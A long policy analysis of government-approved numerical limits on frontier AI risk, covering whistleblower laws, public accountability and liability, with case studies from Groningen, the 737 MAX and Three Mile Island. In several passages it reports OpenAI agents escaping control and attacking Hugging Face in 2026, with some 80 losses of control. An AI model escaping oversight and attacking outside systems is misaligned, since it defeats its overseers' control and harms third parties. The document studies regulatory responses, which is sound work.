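According to AGORA's text, the statute also requires a large developer to give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. The developer doesn't share a report with an executive accused in it. No frontier developer may use a contract to stop a covered employee from making a protected report.

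Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility for these protections and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The California Legislature's analysis dates the Assembly's amendments to September 5, 2025, 24 days before the bill became law.

Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the law's definition of a covered employee excludes contractors, consultants and outside auditors. This omission is serious because developers often hire outsiders to test their models. She also argues that a good-faith belief would not be enough, and that employees would have to show that the risk is foreseeable and material. This somewhat overstates the burden, because the statute requires reasonable cause to believe, a standard that LawAI considers friendly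 to whistleblowers. But an employee would still need a reasonable belief about a very large harm, which few people can estimate with confidence.

The law also covers fewer companies than is commonly thought. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two developers, OpenAI and xAI, that were publicly known to have passed the law's computing threshold.

### Federal, European and British protection

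The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise obtain cutting-edge AI, a violation of federal law related to AI, or a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. They could report to a regulator, the attorney general, a member of Congress or a superior. Anyone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. The bill provides for reinstatement, double back pay and compensation, and no contract could waive these rights.

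Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Congress hadn't passed either version when Sayidali and colleagues described them that August.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill's words "appropriately respond" could let a company accused of retaliation point to any response, even a cosmetic one, and claim that the employee had no protection. The bill's reasonable-belief test reduces this problem, since an employee who was wrong about the response could still be protected. An approved limit would avoid it, because the employee could report a violation of law and the quality of the response wouldn't matter.

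That works only if the limit is federal, because the bill's definition of a violation leaves out state law, as Gitau and colleagues point out. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). An employee who reported a breach of a California limit would have to rely on the bill's danger test or on California's own law. The bill also doesn't clearly cover researchers at independent organizations who test a developer's models without working for it, although they may be the first to see that an estimate is too low.

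Since August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The directive covers contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and it protects a whistleblower's relatives from retaliation connected with the relatives' own work. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true, and they can go public if there is an imminent danger to the public interest. But the report must concern conduct that is unlawful or that defeats the purpose of EU rules, so a limit written into the AI Act would help European employees much as a state limit would help Californians.

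British law has a smaller gap to fill. The Employment Rights Act already protects workers who report a likely danger to anyone's health or safety to a suitable recipient, even if the danger is legal. It also voids contract terms that prevent protected disclosures. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told MPs in October 2026 that they had left over safety concerns, according to the announcement *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still lists weak whistleblower protection among Britain's ten gaps, so it evidently doesn't think covering lawful dangers is enough.

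| Law or bill | Does it protect reports of lawful danger? | Would it protect a report that a developer broke an approved limit? |
|---|---|---|
| California's general law | No | Yes |
| SB 53 | Yes, for covered employees and catastrophic risks | Yes for covered employees, if the limit is part of SB 53's safety rules |
| Proposed federal act | Yes, if the company didn't respond appropriately | Yes, if the limit is federal |
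| EU directive | Only if the conduct defeats the purpose of EU rules | Yes, if the limit is in the AI Act |
| British employment law | Yes, if someone's health or safety is at risk | Yes |

### Do defined standards lead to more reports?

Other industries show that a clear standard can help an employee prove that an employer is breaking it. In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer for the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, noticed that the plant was moving hot fuel from one of its reactors into a storage pool too early. The plant was required to wait 250 hours after shutdown but had sometimes moved fuel after 65. His managers and some of the regulator's own staff had tolerated the practice. The written requirement let him challenge people with far more authority, and the reactor closed in 1995 and never restarted. The effort still took him more than three years, and he said that colleagues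 and managers had harassed him.

Millstone is a single case, so it can't show whether standards make reports more common. A change in Danish aviation law is more useful evidence because the standard stayed the same while protection for people who reported mistakes improved. Danish air traffic controllers already had to keep planes a set distance apart, but they could be punished for reporting a mistake. In 2001 Denmark made reports confidential and largely exempted the people who filed them from penalties. Controllers filed 980 reports in the next year, up from 15. Many concerned minor events, but reports of planes coming too close also rose, from about 15 to between 40 and 50.

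The Danish controllers' experience suggests that even with a defined standard, people make few reports if they expect to suffer for them, although the controllers were reporting their own errors rather than accusing an employer. The American program for securities fraud combines defined violations with protection and money for whistleblowers. According to LawAI, the Securities and Exchange Commission has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012, but that total doesn't show how much the clarity of the rules contributed.

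### How a limit could fail employees, or harm them

A limit could weaken protection for employees who report a risk below it. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000, and a broken safeguard raises the estimated risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000. The risk is five times greater but still legal, so an employee has no violation to report. If she relies on a law that protects reports of "substantial" danger, the company could argue that the state has accepted twice as much risk, and a court might agree. Most Californian employees would lose nothing, because they have no protection for reporting lawful danger, but SB 53's covered employees could lose some of their current protection.

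A published limit helps an employee only if she can compare it with the company's own risk estimate, and a cautious company might restrict that estimate to a few executives and lawyers. If the law didn't require an estimate, the company might never write one down.

Even without that secrecy, most employees know only some of the relevant facts. In the hypothetical weapon example, a safeguard failure rate of 1 in 10 put the total risk at twice the limit. An engineer whose tests showed that rate wouldn't know that the company was in breach unless she could see the rest of the calculation.

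Two OpenAI employees may have been in a similar position before the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which 20 House Democrats said the employees had warned executives months earlier that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. An approved limit would have helped these employees most if the company had been required to show them what it assumed about monitoring in its estimate. They could then have reported that the assumption was false.

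A limit would do little for employees who take their concerns to outsiders. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers. According to Constantin, the company had reportedly inspected their personal phones and found that they used self-deleting Signal messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research. OpenAI said it fired them for breaking its rules on handling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. SB 53's list of people to whom employees can make protected reports doesn't include independent researchers, and adding a risk limit wouldn't change that.

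Legislators could protect employees without setting a numerical risk limit. LawAI argues that whistleblowers should be protected for disclosing risks to public safety even when no company policy is violated. Federal employees have had protection for reporting "substantial and specific" dangers for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts haven't required a catastrophe before someone may speak up. A rule like that would cover an employee who knew that monitoring was inadequate but had never seen a risk estimate. If the only aim is to protect employees, a broad rule of this kind does more than a risk limit.

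An employee who risks her job to report a danger usually wants the authorities to act on her report. LawAI notes that the California attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a reported danger breaks no law. Under a law that only protects reports of danger, she might keep her job while the model stayed on sale. A report that the company had exceeded an approved limit would give the attorney general a violation to pursue.

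## How a published limit lets the public judge developers and governments

An attorney general who receives a report like that might still do nothing. Voters, journalists and legislators could object only if they knew how much risk the law allowed and how much the company had taken. A published limit gives them the first figure, but they need a published risk estimate for the second.

The public can hold the government accountable using the published limit by itself. Officials who approve a limit of 1 in 10,000 have to explain why they didn't choose 1 in 100,000, and critics can compare their limit with those of other countries. According to Behrens and Özcan, France's threshold for reactor failure is ten times stricter than the American one. Americans who think their regulator is too lenient can cite the French figure, which they couldn't do if both governments had promised only "adequate"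 safety.

To judge a developer, the public needs both the limit and the developer's risk estimate. A reporter could then write that a company's estimate was half the limit but had doubled in a year. An insurer could charge riskier developers more. If a policy would pay out $10 billion after a catastrophe, the expected payout is $500,000 a year for a developer with an annual risk of 1 in 20,000, and $10 million for one with a risk of 1 in 1,000. Investors could similarly calculate their expected loss from a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company.

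### What outsiders can compare now

Published safety frameworks give outsiders little of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave each company a score from 0 to 100% on each criterion, with reasons, and combined the scores into a weighted average. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 51%.

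All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. None stated what probability of disaster it would accept. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion. These definitions don't show which company accepts more risk. xAI might tolerate a 1 in 100 chance of its smaller disaster and OpenAI only a 1 in a million chance of its larger one, or the reverse.

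Outsiders also can't tell what a company would do if the risk became too high. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. xAI says in its framework that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". It would be almost impossible to show that xAI had broken that promise. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks are more useful for a company's own learning than for holding it to account, though they accept that some flexibility may be sensible while the science is at an early stage.

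Vague wording also hides changes over time. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of AI research speeding up dangerously. The next version referred only to acceleration from "historical rates" and let the company justify a release by comparing its added risk with its competitors'. Stelling and colleagues had to compare the two texts closely to find these changes. If the company had raised a numerical tolerance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, anyone could have seen that it was ten times looser.

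The scores have weaknesses. They measure documents, so a careful company with a vague framework does badly. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The scores also don't reflect Anthropic's policy of February 2026, which dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. Other groups rank the companies differently. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind in these scores, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that looks at more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

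An approved limit would set the same maximum probability of the same harm for every developer, but outsiders could still misinterpret the developers' risk estimates. A developer that modeled 30 ways a disaster could happen would probably report a higher risk than a rival that modeled three, even if its product were safer. Informed people can differ by a factor of 200 about such risks, so ranking a company at 1 in 20,000 ahead of one at 1 in 15,000 would not show which was safer. Comparing one developer's estimates from year to year is more reliable, as long as its method stays the same.

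### The Dutch limit on earthquake deaths

The Netherlands adopted a numerical limit during a long public dispute about risk, so the case shows how outsiders use one. Gas extraction from the Groningen field, in the north of the country, has caused almost 1,600 earthquakes. The strongest hit the village of Huizinge in August 2012, and in January 2013 the mining regulator advised the government to cut extraction as fast as realistically possible. Extraction instead rose to a record 54 billion cubic meters that year, according to *Groningers before Gas*, by the Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry into Natural Gas Extraction in Groningen.

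In late 2015 the government adopted a limit under which someone in or near a building should have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying because an earthquake made it collapse. The government would temporarily tolerate a chance of up to 1 in 10,000 if work to reduce the risk was coming within a reasonable time.

| Date | Decision | Yearly extraction allowed, in billions of cubic meters | Role of the limit |
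|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | The government sets a cap | 42.5 | None, because it didn't exist yet |
| November 2015 | A court overturns the minister's approval and sets its own cap | 27, or up to 33 in a cold year | None, because the approval came before it |
| May 2017 | The minister lowers the cap from 24 | 21.6 | He can't show that extraction meets it |
| November 2017 | The court overturns his approval but keeps the cap for the time being | 21.6 | He has stopped applying it without a good enough reason |
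| July 2019 | The court overturns a later approval but keeps that year's level | No change | Extraction meets it |

The country's highest administrative court ordered the first cut without relying on the limit. It ruled against the minister because he hadn't properly explained why a deeper cut was impossible or unacceptable, according to the Council of State's summary, *Gas extraction in Groningen temporarily limited to 27 billion cubic metres* (2015).

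By 2017 the limit was in force, but the mining regulator said that no model could yet show how much extraction would meet it. The minister treated this uncertainty as a reason to lower the cap. He also had a simpler warning sign in the density of earthquakes. NAM, the company that ran the field, had to report new safety measures if the area had 0.25 or more earthquakes of at least magnitude 1 per square kilometer in a year, and by March the figure had reached 0.22.

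NAM relied on the limit when it appealed against the cut. Its own model estimated every resident's risk at below 1 in 10,000 and most residents' risk at below 1 in 100,000, and NAM objected that the minister had stopped using such calculations. Residents and local governments also appealed, arguing that the minister knew too little about the risk to allow so much extraction.

According to the Council of State's *New decision needed on gas extraction in Groningen* (2017), the judges called it "unacceptable" that the minister had fixed extraction for five years without assessing the risks. They weren't convinced that a usable estimate was impossible, since analysts could work with wide margins or worst-case assumptions. The minister had relied instead on a forecast that earthquakes would be no more frequent than in 2015, when they had killed nobody. The judges replied that an unacceptable risk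 might be continuing, and that a year can pass without deaths even when people are in great danger. Here the limit made the government more accountable, because the court could compare the minister's decision with his own policy.

Two years later the limit helped the government. The Council of State's *Minister must explain why zero gas extraction takes so long* (2019) reports that the judges accepted the limit and found that extraction would meet it, so the minister didn't have to lower that year's level. The residents still won, and the judges overturned his approval because he hadn't explained why industry, greenhouse growers and exporters couldn't reduce their demand faster in later years.

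### What ended extraction in Groningen

The government decided in March 2018 to end extraction. The parliamentary committee attributes that decision and the earlier cuts to the regulator's advice, public pressure from the region and the court rulings. It also calls a criminal case a "game changer". After campaigners obtained a court order for prosecutors to investigate NAM, its owners, Shell and ExxonMobil, no longer wanted NAM to be liable for the consequences of extraction. In August 2023 the Council of State still let the government extract 2.8 billion cubic meters over another year to secure the country's supply (DutchNews, 2023). The field closed for good in 2024.

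The regulator's public warning may have affected the state's liability more than the limit did. In March 2017 a district court ruled on a claim by 127 residents against NAM and the state. According to a letter to parliament from the Minister van Economische Zaken (2017), the minister responsible for gas, the court found nothing unlawful in the state's conduct before the regulator's warning on January 22, 2013, but did find unlawful conduct between that date and the first court-ordered cut. The limit came into use only at the end of that period.

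Publishing a figure also doesn't guarantee that leaders will notice it. The record extraction of 2013 caused outrage in Groningen and in parliament, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte told the inquiry that he hadn't realized how high it was until 2018. Critics also lacked a figure they badly needed. In late 2012 civil servants learned that the country could manage with about 20 billion cubic meters less from Groningen each year, but they didn't tell the minister, so parliament debated the cuts without knowing how much gas the country needed. An AI limit could leave the public in a similar position if people knew the permitted risk but not how cheaply a developer could go below it.

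Groningen's residents also had a stronger reason to use their limit than most people would have with an AI limit, because it applied to their own homes. The papers for the city's court appeal, Gemeente Groningen's *Collegevoorstel inzake beroepschrift instemmingsbesluit winningsplan Groningenveld 2016*, mention 22,000 homes that inspectors had to check against the limit, and any home that failed was to be reinforced. A limit on AI disasters gives nobody a figure for their own risk. If an event that kills 1,000 people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, and the victims could be anyone on Earth, each person's annual risk of dying from it is about 1 in 80 billion. Few people would go to court over that, even though the total risk might be intolerable, so holding developers and governments to the limit would fall mostly to journalists and campaign groups.

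### The 737 MAX estimate

In the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, the public could see the safety standard but not the regulator's estimate of the risk. US aviation guidance says any failure that would cause a crash should be "extremely improbable", meaning a chance of about 1 in a billion per flight-hour. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software on a Lion Air MAX to push the nose down repeatedly. The plane crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines how pilots should respond if the fault happened again and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

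In December 2018, the FAA estimated internally that, without a fix, the Boeing 737 MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On March 10, 2019, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. The public learned of the estimate nine months later, when a US House committee released it at a hearing.

An outsider with that figure could have compared it with the standard. If a fleet of 4,800 planes flew for 45 years, at 3,000 hours a year each, fifteen crashes would mean one for every 43 million flight-hours, more than 20 times the rate the standard allows. A pilots' union or a newspaper could have asked the FAA why it was letting the plane fly.

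The FAA could have answered that only about 300 of the planes were in service and that, at the estimated rate, the chance of another crash between October and March was less than 1%. The crash that followed suggests that the estimate was much too low, although one event can't prove it. Publishing the estimate in December 2018 would have let other people check its assumptions. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, pointed out at the hearing that the FAA had assumed 99 out of 100 crews would react correctly to the failure, an assumption pilots would have had strong views about.

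It's hard to know whether publication would have grounded the plane. The FAA had the estimate and chose to wait for the software. After the second crash, it grounded the MAX on March 13, after China and the European Union had. A regulator this reluctant might have defended the estimate in public. But airlines and foreign regulators would also have had the estimate, and they could have acted without the FAA. Publication in December 2019 only let Congress assign blame. Steve Dickson, the FAA administrator who answered for the decision to wait, wasn't in the job when the agency made it.

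If an AI law makes the limit public but keeps developers' estimates confidential, the public can't compare the two. Detailed attack scenarios can help attackers, but the total probability doesn't reveal how to build a weapon, so a developer could safely publish it. The public couldn't check the calculation, but it could see when an estimate was above the limit and ask why the model was still on sale.

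### Reassurance and consent

A published limit could also make people less watchful. Many would take "within the government's limit" to mean "safe", especially if the limit were 1 in 10,000, which sounds small. Officials and companies might then treat the lack of protest as agreement.

Research on trust gives this worry some support. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, asked students to rate 25 technologies and activities. For hazards the students knew little about, those who trusted the authorities more saw less risk and more benefit. For familiar hazards, trust was not linked to either. Few people know much about how an AI model could contribute to a mass-casualty attack, so an official figure might reassure only those who trust the government. The study was small and correlational, and it didn't test how people respond to a numerical limit.

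The Groningen case suggests that an official limit doesn't always reassure people. The municipality of Groningen reported in its appeal papers that 29% of households in the earthquake area, more than 15,000, felt unsafe. But those residents had cracked walls to remind them of the danger. An AI risk might give no sign before the disaster, in which case an official figure would have much more influence on how safe people felt.

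But the companies could also use the Dutch limit to reassure the public. It covered only deaths from collapsing buildings, and the parliamentary committee calls it "extremely one-sided" because it left out harms such as the stress of living in a damaged house. Even a house that needed props to stay up counted as safe. The oil companies could call extraction "technically safe" even though an earthquake in October 2022 led to 19 reports of acute danger, one of which required safety measures. Similarly, an AI developer could call its models safe under a limit on events that kill 1,000 people, even if they contributed to many smaller disasters.

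Publishing the uncertainty with a figure can make it less falsely reassuring. Officials may fear losing the public's trust, but the loss could be small. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) found that giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, and less than vague verbal warnings about uncertainty did. However, the experiments used facts such as unemployment figures, and a range for AI risk would be far wider. A developer that reported "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million" might, perhaps deservedly, lose a good deal of trust.

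The problem of consent is harder to solve. Groningen gas earned the Netherlands about €363 billion, which benefited the whole country, but the earthquakes from extracting it hit one region. A national majority could approve that risk without the consent of the people living above the field. The problem would be worse with AI, because a limit approved by Congress would cover deaths in countries like Nigeria or Brazil, whose citizens can't vote for Congress.

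Supporters of a limit can fairly reply that nobody has consented to the present risk either, and that a few companies now choose it with much less public scrutiny. A limit would at least give American voters an official to remove if they thought the number was too high. People in other countries would have a figure to protest against, and their own governments could set a stricter limit for models sold there. A stricter limit wouldn't protect them from an attack planned with a model in the United States.

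## When staying within the limit protects the developer

An approved limit gives regulators, families and employees something to use against a developer that exceeds it. Critics worry more about the developer that stays below it. They claim that compliance would protect the company in court, that nobody would answer for harm that falls below the limit, and that the industry would obtain a lenient limit. A government could avoid one of these problems and still have the others. For example, it might set a strict limit but give developers that comply too much legal protection, or set a lenient limit that gives them none.

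### Compliance as evidence of care

A developer might estimate its risk at 1 in 20,000 a year, half the approved limit, before an attacker uses its model to kill 2,000 people. If the victims' families sued, the developer's lawyers would raise the compliance defense, telling the jury that the government had already weighed AI's benefits against its dangers. They would add that jurors are badly placed to weigh these again, because they hear from the families but never from the people the model helped. If a court accepted this defense in full, the families would lose even if the company could have reduced the risk at little cost.

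American courts don't normally go that far. Breaking a safety law can by itself prove carelessness, but obeying one is only evidence of care, and a jury can still find that a sensible company would have done more. In Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a Ford Pinto that caught fire after another car hit it from behind, even though the Pinto had met the federal safety standards of its day.

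Suppose the AI developer had left out a filter that cost $200,000 a year and would have cut the annual risk from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 40,000. Under a formula from Judge Learned Hand, a developer is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, 2,000 deaths come to $20 billion, and reducing their probability by 1 in 40,000 prevents an expected $500,000 of harm a year. A jury could therefore find the developer negligent, although its risk was well below the limit even without the filter.

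Hurwitz and Lu doubt that courts will treat AI standards as safe harbors, because people are writing these standards before there is much experience of accidents. But they expect judges to defer if a statute or other "positive law" expressly tells them to. Michigan had such a statute from 1996 until 2024. It barred most lawsuits over drugs that the federal Food and Drug Administration had approved, unless the company had misled or bribed the agency. A state could pass a similar law for AI models that meet a government-approved limit.

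Even without such a law, compliance may protect a developer more in practice than in theory. A juror who hears that the company took half the risk the government allowed may not ask whether it should have done more. Compliance also makes it harder for plaintiffs to win punitive damages, which usually require much worse conduct than carelessness.

### When federal law displaces the claim

Most American injury claims rest on state law, and federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, which is known as preemption. A federal limit could therefore end a family's case before a jury heard it. A limit set by California couldn't do this unless California's own law barred the claims. Several Supreme Court decisions show what might determine whether a federal limit blocks a claim.

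In 1992 Alexis Geier drove a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree and was seriously injured. She argued that Honda should have fitted an airbag. Federal rules for that model year required manufacturers to put airbags or other automatic restraints in only some of their cars. In Geier v. American Honda (2000), the Supreme Court ruled against her by 5 to 4 because the Department of Transportation had wanted to introduce several kinds of restraint gradually, and a state-law duty to install airbags would have defeated that plan. She lost even though Congress had written that compliance with a federal standard didn't exempt anyone from liability under common law.

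The Court limited this reasoning in Williamson v. Mazda (2011). A passenger had died wearing a lap belt in a seat where federal rules let Mazda install either that or a lap-and-shoulder belt. Regulators had allowed the choice mainly because of cost, and the Court let the family sue. Justice Breyer, who had also written the Geier opinion, pointed out that if a judgment about cost were enough to block claims, every federal minimum would become a maximum. An agency that chose 1 in 10,000 because a lower limit would cost too much would resemble the regulators in Williamson. It would be more like the regulators in Geier if it deliberately left developers free to try different safeguards to learn which worked best.

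Individual approval of a product can give its manufacturer much stronger protection. Riegel v. Medtronic (2008) arose after a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery. The FDA had approved that model after a type of review that averaged about 1,200 hours, and Medtronic needed permission for any design change that affected safety. Federal law bars states from imposing requirements on medical devices that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Court held, by 8 to 1, that Riegel's claims would impose such requirements and were therefore barred.

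Twelve years earlier, in Medtronic v. Lohr, the Court had allowed a suit over a pacemaker that the FDA had only found equivalent to devices already on sale. That check took about 20 hours. If a federal agency thoroughly reviewed each AI model against a risk limit, and Congress copied the wording of the device law, families would probably lose any claim that an approved model should have been safer. They could still sue if the developer had broken the terms of its approval and state law imposed the same duty.

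People harmed by an approved model might be unable to sue over a dishonest application. In Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court blocked state-law claims that a consultant had helped a company get devices onto the market by deceiving the FDA, because policing such fraud is the agency's job. A developer that understated its risk estimate to get a model approved might therefore answer only to the approving agency for the deception.

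The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in Wyeth v. Levine (2009). Diana Levine lost her forearm after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's nausea drug and the drug entered an artery. The FDA-approved label warned of this danger but didn't rule out the clinic's injection method. The Court upheld her damages 6 to 3 because Congress hadn't expressly displaced state claims over prescription drugs and Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission. An AI developer could usually reduce risk further below a limit without asking permission, so a limit that only sets a maximum is closer to Wyeth than to Riegel.

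The newest ruling favors manufacturers. John Durnell had won damages because Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup carried no cancer warning, but the EPA had approved the label without one. In Monsanto v. Durnell, decided on June 25, the Supreme Court (2026) held 7 to 2 that federal pesticide law displaced his claim, and relied on the nearly identical clause in Riegel. Justice Jackson objected in dissent that the majority had put national uniformity ahead of consumer protection, as News From The States reported. The law firm Dechert reads the decision as also covering other products with similar federal statutes, such as over-the-counter drugs and cosmetics. Congress hasn't passed a clause like this for frontier AI, but Durnell makes the wording of any future clause more important.

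### Three Mile Island and the limit as the whole duty

Nuclear law provides the best example of a numerical limit that became an operator's entire duty of care. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, more than 2,000 people brought claims for injuries they blamed on radiation. Federal rules set maximum radiation levels outside the plant, based on a dose of 0.5 rem a year for a member of the public. The rules also directed operators to keep releases "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), a principle that closely resembles ALARP. The plaintiffs wanted ALARA to be part of the duty of care, so that an operator whose releases were below the maximum could still be liable for not trying hard enough to reduce them further.

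The trial judge, Sylvia Rambo, largely agreed with them. She followed an earlier appeals court ruling that federal law had replaced state law on the duty of care, but she held that the federal duty had three levels. An operator whose releases stayed below a set of low design targets was not liable, and one whose releases exceeded the legal maximum had breached its duty. An operator in between was liable if it hadn't used its best efforts to reduce releases.

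In *In Re TMI* (1995), the Third Circuit held that the maximum radiation levels alone defined the operator's duty, excluding the requirement to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). It reasoned that ALARA would let juries set safety levels plant by plant, a job that belonged to the federal government, and that an operator acting in complete good faith couldn't know beforehand what a jury would demand.

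The courts inferred this result from federal control of nuclear safety, though Congress hadn't clearly ordered it. Its 1988 statute kept state law for nuclear injury claims unless that law was inconsistent with federal law. Another appeals court had taken a similar view in a case against the power company Commonwealth Edison. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission paper (NRC, 1994) quotes that court's conclusion that the commission's regulations are "the sole measure" of the duty.

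The Three Mile Island ruling also helped the plaintiffs. The defendants admitted that radiation at the plant's boundary had exceeded one of the maximum levels, and the court held that this proved the breach. Each plaintiff still had to prove exposure to the released radiation and a resulting injury, but the court rejected the defendants' position that each plaintiff's dose had to exceed the limit. The test cases later failed because the plaintiffs lacked acceptable evidence that radiation had caused their illnesses.

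Under the same rule, an AI developer with a risk of 1 in 20,000 would have met its whole duty, and the critics are right that the families couldn't argue about the $200,000 filter. The supporters are right about a developer with a risk of 5 in 10,000, which would have breached its duty, so the families would have to prove only causation and their losses.

### The European defense

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, complying with the law protects a manufacturer only if it proves that a legal requirement made the product defective. Suppose a law obliged developers to give the emergency services a master key to their systems, and an attacker stole the key. The developer could argue that the requirement caused the defect.

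A limit of 1 in 10,000 allows a developer to take some risk but doesn't require it to. If its model led to a disaster, the developer could therefore hardly argue that the limit had made the model unsafe. A European court would still consider safety requirements when deciding whether the model was defective, so compliance would count as evidence, much as it does in an American negligence case.

The directive also provides a defense for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict it. A developer might use this defense if a model behaved in a way that surprised every expert, but would struggle to use it if the developer had described the behavior in its own risk estimate.

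### When a limit is only a minimum

Supporters can reply that legal protection doesn't follow automatically from an approved limit. The closest precedents suggest different results for different kinds of limit.

| Kind of AI limit | Closest precedent | Would compliance block a damages claim? |
|---|---|---|
| A state sets a maximum and doesn't address liability | The ordinary negligence rule | No, it would be evidence of care |
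| A federal agency sets a maximum, and developers may always do better | Wyeth and Williamson | Probably not |
| A federal agency deliberately preserves a choice of safeguards | Geier | Yes, if the claim would remove that choice |
| A federal agency approves each model, and Congress bars different state requirements | Riegel and Durnell | Usually, unless the developer broke the terms of approval |
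| The federal government takes full control of AI safety | Three Mile Island | Yes, because the limit is the whole duty |

This is a good argument against the view that every official limit shields developers from responsibility for the risks they create. It is less reassuring about federal limits, because Geier and the nuclear cases show that courts can infer protection from liability that Congress never clearly wrote into law.

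### Harm below the official line

Critics also expect officials to neglect dangers that a limit doesn't cover. If the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills 1,000 or more people, a model with a 1 in 10 chance each year of a disaster that kills 500 would comply, even though it would cause 50 expected deaths a year. A model exactly at the limit, whose disaster would kill 1,000 people, would cause 0.1 expected deaths a year.

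SB 53 has already produced a dispute of this kind, over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents. The threshold in dispute determines what a developer must report, not how much risk it may take. The law requires developers to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office added that the law wasn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

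Because SB 53 didn't compel a report, OpenAI had much more control over what outsiders learned. It published its own account and let in investigators from the research organizations METR and Redwood Research. Their review covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded.

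State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener has an interest in defending his own bill, though the lack of audits supports his point about what outsiders could find out.

The best reply is that other officials acted anyway. On August 3, a week before the hearing, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other states wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They told the company to preserve eleven categories of documents and protect whistleblowers, and asked it to stop internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them responsibly. The threshold in SB 53 didn't stop them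 from getting involved, though the letter wasn't a penalty.

California's own lawsuit followed in November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders against the alleged practices, any profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, 400 times as much. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000.

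But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. OpenAI says the state's suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

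Victims might also have a claim that doesn't depend on carelessness. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, proposes treating advanced AI like blasting with dynamite, where the operator pays for the harm even if it was careful. Compliance with a limit would then not be a defense unless federal law displaced the claim. But Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied this rule to physical harm, so stolen data might not qualify.

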